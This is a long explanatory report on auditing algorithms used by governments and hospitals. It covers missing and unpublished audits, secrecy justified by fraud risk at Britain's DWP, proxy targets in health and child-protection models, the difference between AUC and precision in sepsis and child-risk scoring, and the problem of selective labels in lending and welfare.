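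The number of systems in use is no more certain than the number audited. Some of the audited systems may not be among the 234, and registers have often been incomplete even where the law requires them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

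The count of audits is also hard to reproduce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the strictest total at roughly ten to fifteen, but they name only six published audits that fit their definition. The broader total would pass twenty if they counted GobLab's assessments one by one and added their own thirteen in Africa and Asia. They call the Robot Laura audit second-party in some places and third-party in another. Eticas, their auditing organisation, carried out several of the audits they list and has an interest in the finding that there are too few audits. They may also have missed reports by national audit offices or in languages they don't read.

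Even so, they are probably right that audits are rare. They name their cases, so anyone who knows of another can add it. Even if Latin America had five times as many published strict audits as they found, the total would be only 15, against at least 234 recorded systems. The count is enough to show that very few systems have been audited, but not to calculate a percentage.

It is harder to say how much better richer countries do. The Department for Work and Pensions' record in Britain's algorithmic transparency register has a field for impact assessments but none for an outside audit, so the register can't show how many of its 125 tools have had one. A 2024 government study found 524 firms in Britain's large AI assurance industry, but that figure doesn't show how many audits have been done. In a 2022 survey of people who described themselves as working in algorithmic auditing, only 37% had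 ever taken part in an audit.

### Refused access and unreleased reports

Auditors can be refused access even to systems they know exist. The Indian state of Telangana uses Samagra Vedika to identify which records in different government databases belong to the same person, and mistakes can affect whether someone gets welfare. Amnesty International tried to audit the system and was refused access. In 2024 it instead published its intended method and its findings on human rights. A local claimants' group without Amnesty's money, lawyers and international reputation would have had even less chance of getting access.

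Outsiders can sometimes evaluate a system without access to it. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee and measured delays and rejections by caste. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed how the Salta system worked from its published methodology and found that its training data was contaminated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that evaluators mostly need to know what happened to people and seldom need the inner workings of a model. That is right, but the agency often holds the data on outcomes too. Without DWP's case files, for example, nobody outside the department can work out how many honest claimants its model flagged.

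An auditor with good access may be unable to tell the public what it found. Eticas audited a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The international body that had funded the system prompted the audit, and Eticas got broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement. Eticas found that the system worked in practice as a detector of poverty. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the report remains unpublished. Eticas also audited a national job-matching algorithm in 2020 and 2021, using records on more than 25,000 job seekers, and that report is unpublished too.

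Galdon Clavell and Magaard have now described both audits without naming the countries. Their account is useful to other auditors, but a parent in the country concerned can't use it to challenge a decision, and other researchers can't check it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether the ministry in charge of the child-risk system adopted any of their recommendations. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the Robot Laura audit and published it in full.

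Confidential assurances pose a similar problem in Britain. When the IMA closed its inquiry into the advances model, it said DWP had satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model." But DWP acknowledged in its published assessment that the model was more likely to refer people from abroad than UK nationals. Both statements can be true, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality. The IMA discussed the assessment with DWP and also used published documents, but the data DWP showed it privately is classified, so nobody else can judge whether that data outweighs the published disparity.

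### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

Officials have a serious reason for some of this secrecy. Mark Cheeseman, who runs the Public Sector Fraud Authority, told the Public Accounts Committee that publishing every check would give a capable and committed adversary "a guidebook on how to defraud" the public sector. He especially opposed revealing which checks the government has decided not to make. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, broadly agreed that there is a balance to strike. He said transparency is generally right, and that whether a disclosure would help fraudsters matters more than whether it would embarrass the government.

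DWP has relied heavily on this argument. It withheld 17 fields in its public record of the advances model under an exemption for information whose release could hamper crime prevention or detection. According to Big Brother Watch, the department has even refused to disclose which coding languages it uses, and now withholds some kinds of information it used to release.

Whether the argument works depends on the fact in question:

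| Fact about a fraud model | How a fraudster might use it | What DWP has disclosed about the advances model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their weights | Change the details that raise the score | Only that it uses "claim characteristics" |
| Number of requests it handles | Estimate the odds of a check | Withheld from the record |
| Amount of training data | No obvious use | Withheld |
| Performance against random checks | No obvious use | About three times better |
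| Results by age and nationality | Perhaps choose which stolen identities to use | Published in a separate assessment |

The case for secrecy is strongest for inputs, weights and thresholds. If a fraudster knew that a certain kind of address raised the score, they could use another. But secrecy doesn't protect this information completely. According to DWP's record, someone whose request is declined can make another, so a patient fraudster could vary their requests and see what gets through. DWP makes this harder by also sending random low-scoring requests for checking, so a check doesn't prove that the score was high.

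Error rates don't show fraudsters how to evade a model, although learning that it misses half of all fraud may make them bolder. Precision is even less useful to them, because it mainly shows how many of the people the department flagged were flagged wrongly. DWP has already told Parliament that over three years its employees rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk, saving less than £5 million. Dividing 7,000 by the number of high-risk referrals in the same period would give the model's precision as DWP measures it. The number of referrals isn't public, and it is hard to see how publishing it would help anybody evade the model.

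Whether to publish results by group is harder to decide. A gang with a stock of stolen identities might use them to pick the identities that the model flags least often. DWP gave a similar reason for withholding its fairness results in its 2023–24 accounts, saying they would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", as the Public Law Project reported. A year later it published results by age and nationality. The department evidently decided that the risk was acceptable, which makes its original refusal less convincing.

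Another problem is that departments apply the exemption to themselves. Mian confirmed to MPs that each department decides what to leave out of its ATRS record, following central guidance. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's sister publication that people can complain and seek enforcement if they think a freedom-of-information refusal is unjustified, but not when a department uses the same exemption in the register. The Public Accounts Committee has asked for guidance that "maximises transparency without assisting fraudsters", but departments have little reason to withhold less unless there is some way to challenge their refusals.

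Details that must be kept from fraudsters can still be shared with an auditor, who can inspect a model in confidence and publish its error rates without its weights. Most public systems have nothing to do with fraud. Of the 125 British records, 114 don't mention it. The two unreleased audits in Latin America were of systems for protecting children and matching people to jobs, and a fraudster would probably have gained little from either report.

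## Testing whether a score predicts the right thing, and how often it errs

An auditor with access to a scoring system should find out what its model was trained to predict before measuring error rates, because those rates depend on what counts as a right answer. A model can predict its target very well and still pick out the wrong people if the target is a poor substitute for what the deployer cares about.

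Nearly every decision-support system relies on such a substitute, called a proxy target. Databases don't record whether someone "needs care" or "is in danger at home", so developers train the model on something they do record, such as a hospital bill or a court order. For example, DWP has no record of which advance requests were fraudulent, so it counts its employees' refusals instead.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

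Many American health systems use an algorithm to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. A large academic hospital gave the researchers unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, and they did not contact the manufacturer until they had finished.

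The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

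The algorithm did not use race. It was built to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong with the algorithm.

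But cost is a biased measure of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when they have insurance, and because discrimination or distrust can reduce the care that Black patients receive. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to rank Black patients too low for how ill they were.

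To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better target might achieve less, because the simulation closed the whole gap in illness. The researchers tested this separately by training three new models on the same data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

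| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model became only somewhat worse at identifying expensive patients. A developer could have defended any of the three targets. If the programme exists to save money, total cost is a reasonable choice. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost or illness. An auditor can measure the effects of each target, but choosing between them depends on the programme's purpose, which the health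 system has to decide.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a patient is diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap was probably larger than the study found.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

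In public, the manufacturer was less receptive. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, names it as Optum and reports that the company called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems also use many other kinds of data to select patients. The tool should work that way, but at the hospital in the study, the doctors' extra information hardly changed the racial make-up of the programme.

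Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a measure for finding bias in a health dataset instead of in the finished model. It uses learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes as it gets more data. For models already in use, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking for biased results. Hospitals also seem to check this type of tool less than others. They were less likely to evaluate models for outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

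### A target chosen because it was predictable

Eticas found a more troubling proxy in the Latin American child-protection system it audited in 2019 and 2020. The model combines 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month it produces lists for childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggests an alert for any child in the top 5% of estimated risk.

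The model estimates how likely a child is to enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, but caseworkers see the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, this target was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best, although it was not the closest to a violation of the child's rights. Many children who suffer severe violations never enter such a programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of the case. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases, and may miss the kinds of children the agency has always overlooked.

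The choice of separation as the target is partly defensible, because separation is a serious step and the agency records it reliably. A broader target, such as any report to the agency, would include many mistaken reports. But choosing a target by how well a model predicts it favors outcomes that are recorded consistently, even if they have little to do with harm. One way to test the choice would be to compare the scores with evidence not used in training, such as hospital admissions for injuries.

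The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information out of the training and test data, yet the system scores them every month. Nobody has measured how often the model is wrong about these children. An auditor can find this kind of mistake without advanced statistics by comparing the rules for who went into the training data with the list of people who get a score.

The model also gave large weights to facts that rarely appear in the records. For instance, only 0.3% of the training records mentioned substance abuse by the mother. With so few examples, the model can't reliably estimate how much such a fact matters. Eticas recommended removing these variables from the model and handling them with explicit rules.

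### How an AUC of 0.94 can go with a precision of 4%

The child-protection model's headline result was a high AUC of 0.94, but at the threshold for alerts it detected 73% of the children who were later separated, missing about one in four. Separation is rare, affecting roughly 3 children in 1,000.

As an illustration, the table applies these rates to all 3.9 million children. The audit tested the model on data that left some children out, and only pilot municipalities receive the lists.

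| | Separated from family | Not separated | All children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 5%) | 8,540 | 186,460 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,160 | 3,701,840 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

The model is far better than chance, since a flagged child is about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child. But its precision is only about 4.4% (8,540 of 195,000 flagged children), so a caseworker who visited 100 flagged families would meet only four or five whose child was later separated.

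An AUC of 0.94 is compatible with this because AUC measures how often a randomly chosen separated child scores higher than a randomly chosen other child. The system flags the first child 73% of the time and leaves the second unflagged about 95.2% of the time. Both happen in about 69.5% of pairs, which the flag alone therefore puts in the right order. It puts about 1.3% in the wrong order. In the remaining 29%, both children are on the same side of the threshold, and only their exact scores distinguish them. If the model orders about 84% of those pairs correctly, the AUC comes to 0.94.

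That calculation doesn't use the rate of 3 in 1,000. Each pair contains one separated child and one other child, but the population has about 332 other children for every separated child. Wrongly flagging 4.8% of the other children is a low error rate, but it means more than 186,000 children are wrongly flagged.

The rarity of separation lowers precision, as in the invented benefit example, and neither the AUC nor the detection rate reflects this drop. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that rarity inflates the AUC, which is not strictly correct.

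Eticas recommended showing caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC, so that they understand what the model misses. That would help a caseworker who is inclined to ignore a child because there was no alert. A caseworker who receives an alert also needs to know the precision, or they may treat the alert as near-proof of danger.

Whether 4.4% is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. A false alarm does most families little harm if it brings an offer of help, but it could do considerable harm to families who did nothing wrong if it starts an investigation. Some of the 186,460 may also be in real danger even though nobody separated them from their families, and data on separations can't show how many.

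### The same sepsis model in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of electronic patient records, released a model to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several tests by outside researchers, including a 2021 validation by Andrew Wong and others, found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across these tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random ranking, to 0.83.

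One likely reason was that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based partly on the prescription may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published the first outside test across several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four systems just after the new version went live. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

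| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. Emory detected 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold of 37, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to do the same. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, or get far more alerts.

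The new version was better than the original on every measure at every site. On the same encounters, the original had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and precision from 7% to 14%. The new version still performed reasonably well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The typical useful warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site.

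Precision depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. The figures in the table treat a whole hospital visit as one case, and a warning counts as correct if sepsis follows at any point in the visit. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If a warning counts as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, precision falls to 2% to 4%, and staff must assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

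The 60% detection rate also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total. This may matter less than it seems, because staff are often already watching patients who arrive so ill. Wong and colleagues also had to define sepsis partly by whether a patient received cultures and antibiotics, so cases that nobody treated are missing from the data. Their study didn't test whether the alerts save lives.

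Developers' own figures are often too optimistic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests of five Epic models, including one that predicts missed appointments, and found lower and more variable AUCs than Epic had reported. The new sepsis model is an exception so far. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the AUCs at three of the four health systems fell within or above that range. The outside tests also showed how much the threshold and the precision vary, which hospital managers could not have learned from the AUC.

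### Robot Laura's alarms and missed deaths

Robot Laura, the Brazilian software that warns hospitals when patients may be deteriorating, predicts death in hospital from vital signs, age, sex, ward and length of stay. Its warning threshold is deliberately low. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021) reports the Eticas audit, which examined 2,874 records from one hospital. The developer took part voluntarily.

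After the auditors excluded a few children from the data, 2,867 patients remained, of whom 421 died. The software had flagged 818 patients, including 398 of those who died, for a detection rate of about 95% and a precision of about 49%. Precision is much higher than in the child-protection example, largely because the outcome was much more common, with about 15% of patients dying.

The auditors describe this as over-prediction, because the system predicted death for 31.2% of men, when 17.4% died, and for 26.2% of women, when 12.3% died. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which flagged any patient with a score above 0.069. That score should mean a risk of about 7%, and most patients with that risk survive, so the system will flag many more people than die. According to the audit, the threshold mainly reflected how many alerts the staff could respond to. Flagging too many patients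 may well be sensible if the alternative is missing someone who could have been saved.

But the scores also overstated the risk of death for both sexes. If a score of 0.05 means a 5% risk, about 5% of patients with that score should die, but the auditors found that fewer did. The scores were least reliable in the middle of the range, and the auditors recommended recalibrating the model, especially around the cut-off. A hospital could still use inflated scores to rank patients, but doctors who read them as probabilities would be misled.

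The proxy also makes precision hard to interpret here. If a patient survives after the staff respond to an alert, the alert counts as a false alarm. Some of the 420 apparent false alarms may therefore be successes. To find out how many, an auditor would need to know what the staff did after each alert.

The audit's most striking warning concerns women aged 18 to 39. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the system most often underestimates the risk of deterioration for younger women, and the audit recommended telling hospital staff so. The published counts offer only weak support for this:

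| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Patients | Deaths | Deaths missed | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 217 | 12 | 1 | 28 | 39% |
| Men | 143 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 68% |

The system missed 8.3% of deaths among young women and 5.0% among young men, but each figure reflects a single missed death. Among the young women, that was one of 12 deaths, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. Women aged 40 to 59 also had a higher miss rate than men of the same age, but that comparison is based on only four missed deaths among women and two among men.

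There is better evidence that the system raises more false alarms for young women: of the 28 it flagged, 17 survived, compared with nine of the 28 young men. The auditors took this low precision as another sign that the system underestimates young women's risk, but false alarms suggest the opposite. Their broader conclusion, that the system predicts less well for women under 40, is reasonable, although it too rests on small numbers. A hospital that wants to know whether the system misses young women would need records from many more of them.

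Anyone can redo this calculation because the bank published the counts. Someone who read only the 2026 paper would see a miss rate for young women 1.43 times the comparison group's, but would not learn that this ratio depended on one death.

### How many hospitals test their models

The differences among the four health systems are a strong reason for each hospital to test its models on its own patients. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had tested them for accuracy with their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, MedTech Dive reported.

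Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in a health system were more likely to test their predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals that had built their own models were also more likely to test than those that used one from their records vendor (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). A hospital able to build a model also has people who can test it. As a result, the hospitals with the least expertise rely most on the vendor's own figures.

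By the 2024 round of the survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. For bias, the share rose from 44% to 57%. The figures in Nong's study are close to the 2023 figures, so they probably leave out hospitals that had tested only some of their models. Including those hospitals brings the 2024 totals to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias.

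These results are self-reported by hospitals, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. That year, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The survey also didn't measure how good the tests were. A hospital that calculated an AUC once could answer yes, and so could one that regularly checks precision and missed cases at the threshold its staff use.

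### What medical-device regulators review

Regulators examine some clinical software before hospitals can use it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets out which kinds count as medical devices and so fall under regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Type of software | Medical device under US law? |
|---|---|
| Analyses medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings | Yes |
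| Detects an emergency such as sepsis and raises an alarm | Yes, according to FDA guidance from 2022 |
| Gives a clinician recommendations whose basis the clinician can check independently | Generally no |
| Handles billing or scheduling, predicts future use of care from past insurance claims, or manages the health of a patient population | No |

The last row covers the type of algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Congress treated such software as administrative, although it helps decide which patients get extra care. Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance by the time the agency published its guidance on alarms. The FDA loosened parts of that guidance in January 2026.

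The European Union makes a similar distinction. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, while billing and scheduling software is not. Most software that counts as a device needs approval from an outside certification body, but hospitals that build a device for their own use are exempt from most of the procedure.

Even where the law requires a regulator's approval, software still needs a local test. The regulator normally relies on the developer's evidence and decides before most of the hospitals that will use the software have tried it. It also can't know which threshold each hospital will need. Child-protection scores and benefit-fraud models fall outside medical-device law, so no medical regulator checks what they are built to predict or how often they err.

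## Testing when refused and unchecked cases leave no result

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for the problem that arises when a deployer knows the outcome only for the cases that someone chose to approve, treat or check. A lender has this problem because it sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. A hospital, by contrast, can follow the patients its sepsis model did not flag and find out which of them became ill.

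### What a lender can't see

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. Its model predicts that people with a long credit history will repay and people with a short one will default, so the lender accepts the first group and refuses the second.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Would default | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history (accepted) | 600 | 570 | 30 | 570 repaid, 30 defaulted |
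| Short credit history (refused) | 400 | 340 | 60 | Nothing |

In the lender's records, 570 of the 600 accepted applicants repaid, as the model predicted, so the model looks 95% accurate. Among all 1,000 applicants, it was right about those 570 and the 60 refused applicants who would have defaulted, so its accuracy was 63%. The other 340 refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender's records don't show them as mistakes.

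The lender may still be right to refuse people with short histories, since a default rate of 15% could cost it more than it earns in interest. But it can't tell from its records whether the rate is 15%, 3% or 50%.

Retraining the model on newer data doesn't help, because the new data also cover only people with long histories. A careless developer might fill in the missing results by counting every refused applicant as a default. The new model would then learn that short histories always end in default, and the lender would keep refusing the same people with more confidence.

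### Fraud turns up where somebody looks

In welfare, the results are missing for approved claims rather than refused ones. An agency pays most claims without a special check, so it records any fraud among them as a correct payment.

Suppose two towns each have 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. The agency checks 800 claims at random in the northern town and finds 40 frauds. It checks 200 at random in the southern town and finds 10. If a developer treats all the unchecked claims as honest, fraud appears to be four times as common in the north (4% against 1%), and a model trained on those records will send even more checks there. Training only on the checked claims would avoid this mistake because the checks within each town were random, but it would not be enough if staff had chosen claims that already looked suspicious.

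DWP feeds the outcomes of reviews back into its Universal Credit advances model, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In its public record of the model, DWP doesn't explain how it treats unchecked requests in training.

A lender knows how many of the people it accepted defaulted, but not how many of those it refused would have repaid. A benefit agency checks the people it flags, so it knows how many were cleared by staff, but not how much fraud it paid in cases it didn't check. The agency can therefore calculate precision (the share of its flags that were correct) from its own files, but it has to do extra work to calculate the detection rate (the share of all fraud that it flags).

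In July 2025, an MP asked whether DWP collects data on errors and false positives from its fraud-detection algorithms. The minister pointed to the department's newly published fairness assessment (Western, 2025, *Social Security Benefits*), which compares the precision of referrals between groups but doesn't give the precision itself.

### Estimating the missing results

The cheapest remedy in lending is reject inference. An analyst uses the accepted applicants to estimate how the refused ones would have behaved, then trains or tests the model on both groups. This requires little more than the analyst's time, but it usually assumes that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded details behave alike.

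Refused applicants often don't default at the same rate as accepted applicants with similar records. Suppose loan officers had made exceptions for 40 of the 400 people with short credit histories, after telephoning their employers, and only two of the 40 defaulted. Simple reject inference would apply the same 5% rate to the other 360 and predict 18 defaults, when the true number is 58. The prediction is too low because the officers chose the 40 using what they learned from the calls, which isn't in the data. The lender could go from refusing too many of these applicants to accepting too many, and it could not detect the error from its records beforehand.

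Comparing strict and lenient officials provides better evidence. Suppose two loan officers are each randomly assigned 200 applicants with short histories. The strict officer approves 40, of whom two default, and the lenient officer approves 120, of whom 12 default. The lenient officer's 80 extra approvals led to ten extra defaults, so the default rate among applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve is about 12.5%. Jon Kleinberg and other researchers compared judges in this way to study bail decisions in New York, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them.

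This method also takes little extra work, because the officials have already made the decisions. But it fails if the lenient officer receives easier cases, or if the two officers disagree about who is risky and not just about how much risk to take. It also provides no evidence about the 80 people whom even the lenient officer refused. The method requires officials who differ in whom they choose, so it can't be used when a model applies one threshold to every request. An agency could still get similar evidence about borderline cases by moving the threshold for a while.

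Outside data can fill some of the gaps. A credit reference agency can often tell a lender whether an applicant it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But the lender has to pay for the data, the other loan may have been smaller or more expensive, and people every lender refused still have no result.

DWP uses real-time income data from the tax authority in a similar way. But three of the models it has been developing since 2022–23 look for undeclared self-employment income, savings and live-in partners, which payroll records are unlikely to reveal. Matching records is also unreliable. The National Audit Office found that staff at one DWP service centre could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match a claimant's records.

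An agency may also have useful data from an earlier policy. DWP once required all Universal Credit claimants to attend an appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Records from a period when staff checked everyone don't have the selection problem. But they go out of date, because fraudsters who apply online may behave differently from people who had to turn up in person.

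### Checking some cases at random

A control sample avoids most of these assumptions. The deployer picks some cases at random, whatever their score, and records their outcomes. The lender in the example could accept 100 of the 400 people it would normally refuse. About 15 would default, so the lender could estimate the whole group's default rate at roughly 9% to 23%. If each default cost £1,000, the test would cost about £15,000, minus the interest from the other 85 borrowers. The people who default would also be worse off, which is a reason to keep the sample small and the loans modest.

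A control sample takes up a benefit agency's staff time and inconveniences honest claimants. The National Audit Office's figures for Targeted Case Review, DWP's programme for checking existing Universal Credit claims, suggest what one might cost. A contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 cases for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each, although DWP staff still had to make any decisions about entitlement. At that rate, a thousand random reviews would cost around £270,000. They would also require a thousand households to send evidence within two weeks or risk having their payments suspended.

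DWP already selects some of these reviews at random to check for new types of error. In 2024–25, 20% of all reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. To judge whether its selection rules find incorrect claims more often than random selection does, one would need the separate percentage for the random cases. The same comparison would be a good test of the model DWP is trying out for choosing reviews.

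The department also measures fraud and error each year without relying on any model. A specialist team checks a sample of claims, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) *Fraud and error in the benefit system*. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) says that the sampled benefits made up 91% of spending in 2025–26, and that DWP overpaid an estimated 8.5% of Universal Credit spending. That percentage is a share of money, so it can't be compared with the 20% of reviewed claims that were incorrect.

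The annual sample measures the fraud and error that get past all of the department's controls combined, but it doesn't show which claims a particular model would have caught. DWP could find that out cheaply by scoring the sampled claims with the model and comparing the scores with the specialists' findings. The sample might contain too few cases of a rare fraud to test some models well, but it would be close to a ready-made test for common errors.

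Even when cases are selected at random, someone still has to decide what counts as an error and who made it. The head of the National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that DWP sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits, even though its own records show what they receive. A model trained on those labels could learn to treat the department's mistakes as signs of a risky claimant.

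### What "2.9 times more effective" means

The advances model has its own control sample. Employees aren't told which referrals came from the model, so they can't simply agree with it. According to DWP's fairness assessment, the model was 2.9 times more effective than the random sample at identifying fraudulent requests in 2024–25.

However, the description of the sample is confusing. DWP writes that it combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, without any weighting, the ratio could never be above 2. Suppose employees refused 30 of 100 high-risk requests. Even if they refused none of 100 low-risk requests, the refusal rate for the whole sample would be 15%, which is half the high-risk rate of 30%.

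"Equal proportions" must therefore mean something else. DWP may have taken the same percentage of each type, such as 1% of high-risk requests and 1% of low-risk ones, which would give a sample with the same mix as the population. Or it may have taken equal numbers of each and weighted them to match the population. Either way, 2.9 is the model's precision divided by the prevalence of fraud, with DWP's employees judging which requests were fraudulent.

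The ratio also means that the model's detection rate, the share of all fraud it catches, is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. An agency that flagged 10% of requests at random would catch about 10% of the fraud, while the model would catch about 29% by flagging the same share. Because the detection rate can't exceed 100%, the model can't be flagging more than about 34% of requests.

That leaves many possibilities open. Schofield's figure of about 7,000 rejected requests over three years is roughly 2,300 a year. The table assumes one million requests a year and shows three models that would fit both that figure and the 2.9.

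| Share of requests flagged | Flagged per year | Flagged but then approved | Precision | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,700 | 23% | 3% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 47,700 | 4.6% | 15% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 197,700 | 1.2% | 58% |

A model in the top row would delay few honest people but miss nearly all the fraud. One in the bottom row would catch more than half of the fraud, but would delay almost 200,000 requests a year that employees then approved. If each fraudulent request costs about as much as the ones the model stopped (around £630), all three rows are consistent with DWP's estimate that fraud and error cost up to £60 million on advances in 2024–25. The calculation is rough because it mixes one year's ratio with a three-year average, but more precise rounding wouldn't narrow the range much.

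The fairness assessment also gives no sample size or margin of error for the 2.9 ratio. In the middle row, about 1.6% of all requests would be fraudulent, so a control sample of 1,000 would contain about 16 frauds. With so few frauds, the true ratio could be anywhere from just under 2 to about 5. A sample of 10,000 would narrow that range to roughly 2.5 to 3.4.

DWP may have no formal random programme to measure advances fraud, but it must have at least a rough estimate, because to calculate the 2.9 it had to divide by the share of fraudulent requests in its random sample. The sample may be small, and an employee's refusal is not a full investigation, so there may be good reasons not to treat the estimate as an official statistic. DWP could still publish it with those warnings.

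Without such an estimate, the department's statement that the model contributed to "more than halving" the scale of the problem is hard to support. DWP put advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22, just before the model went live, and at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud could have halved, stayed level or risen. DWP also credits its controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud than the model stopped directly.

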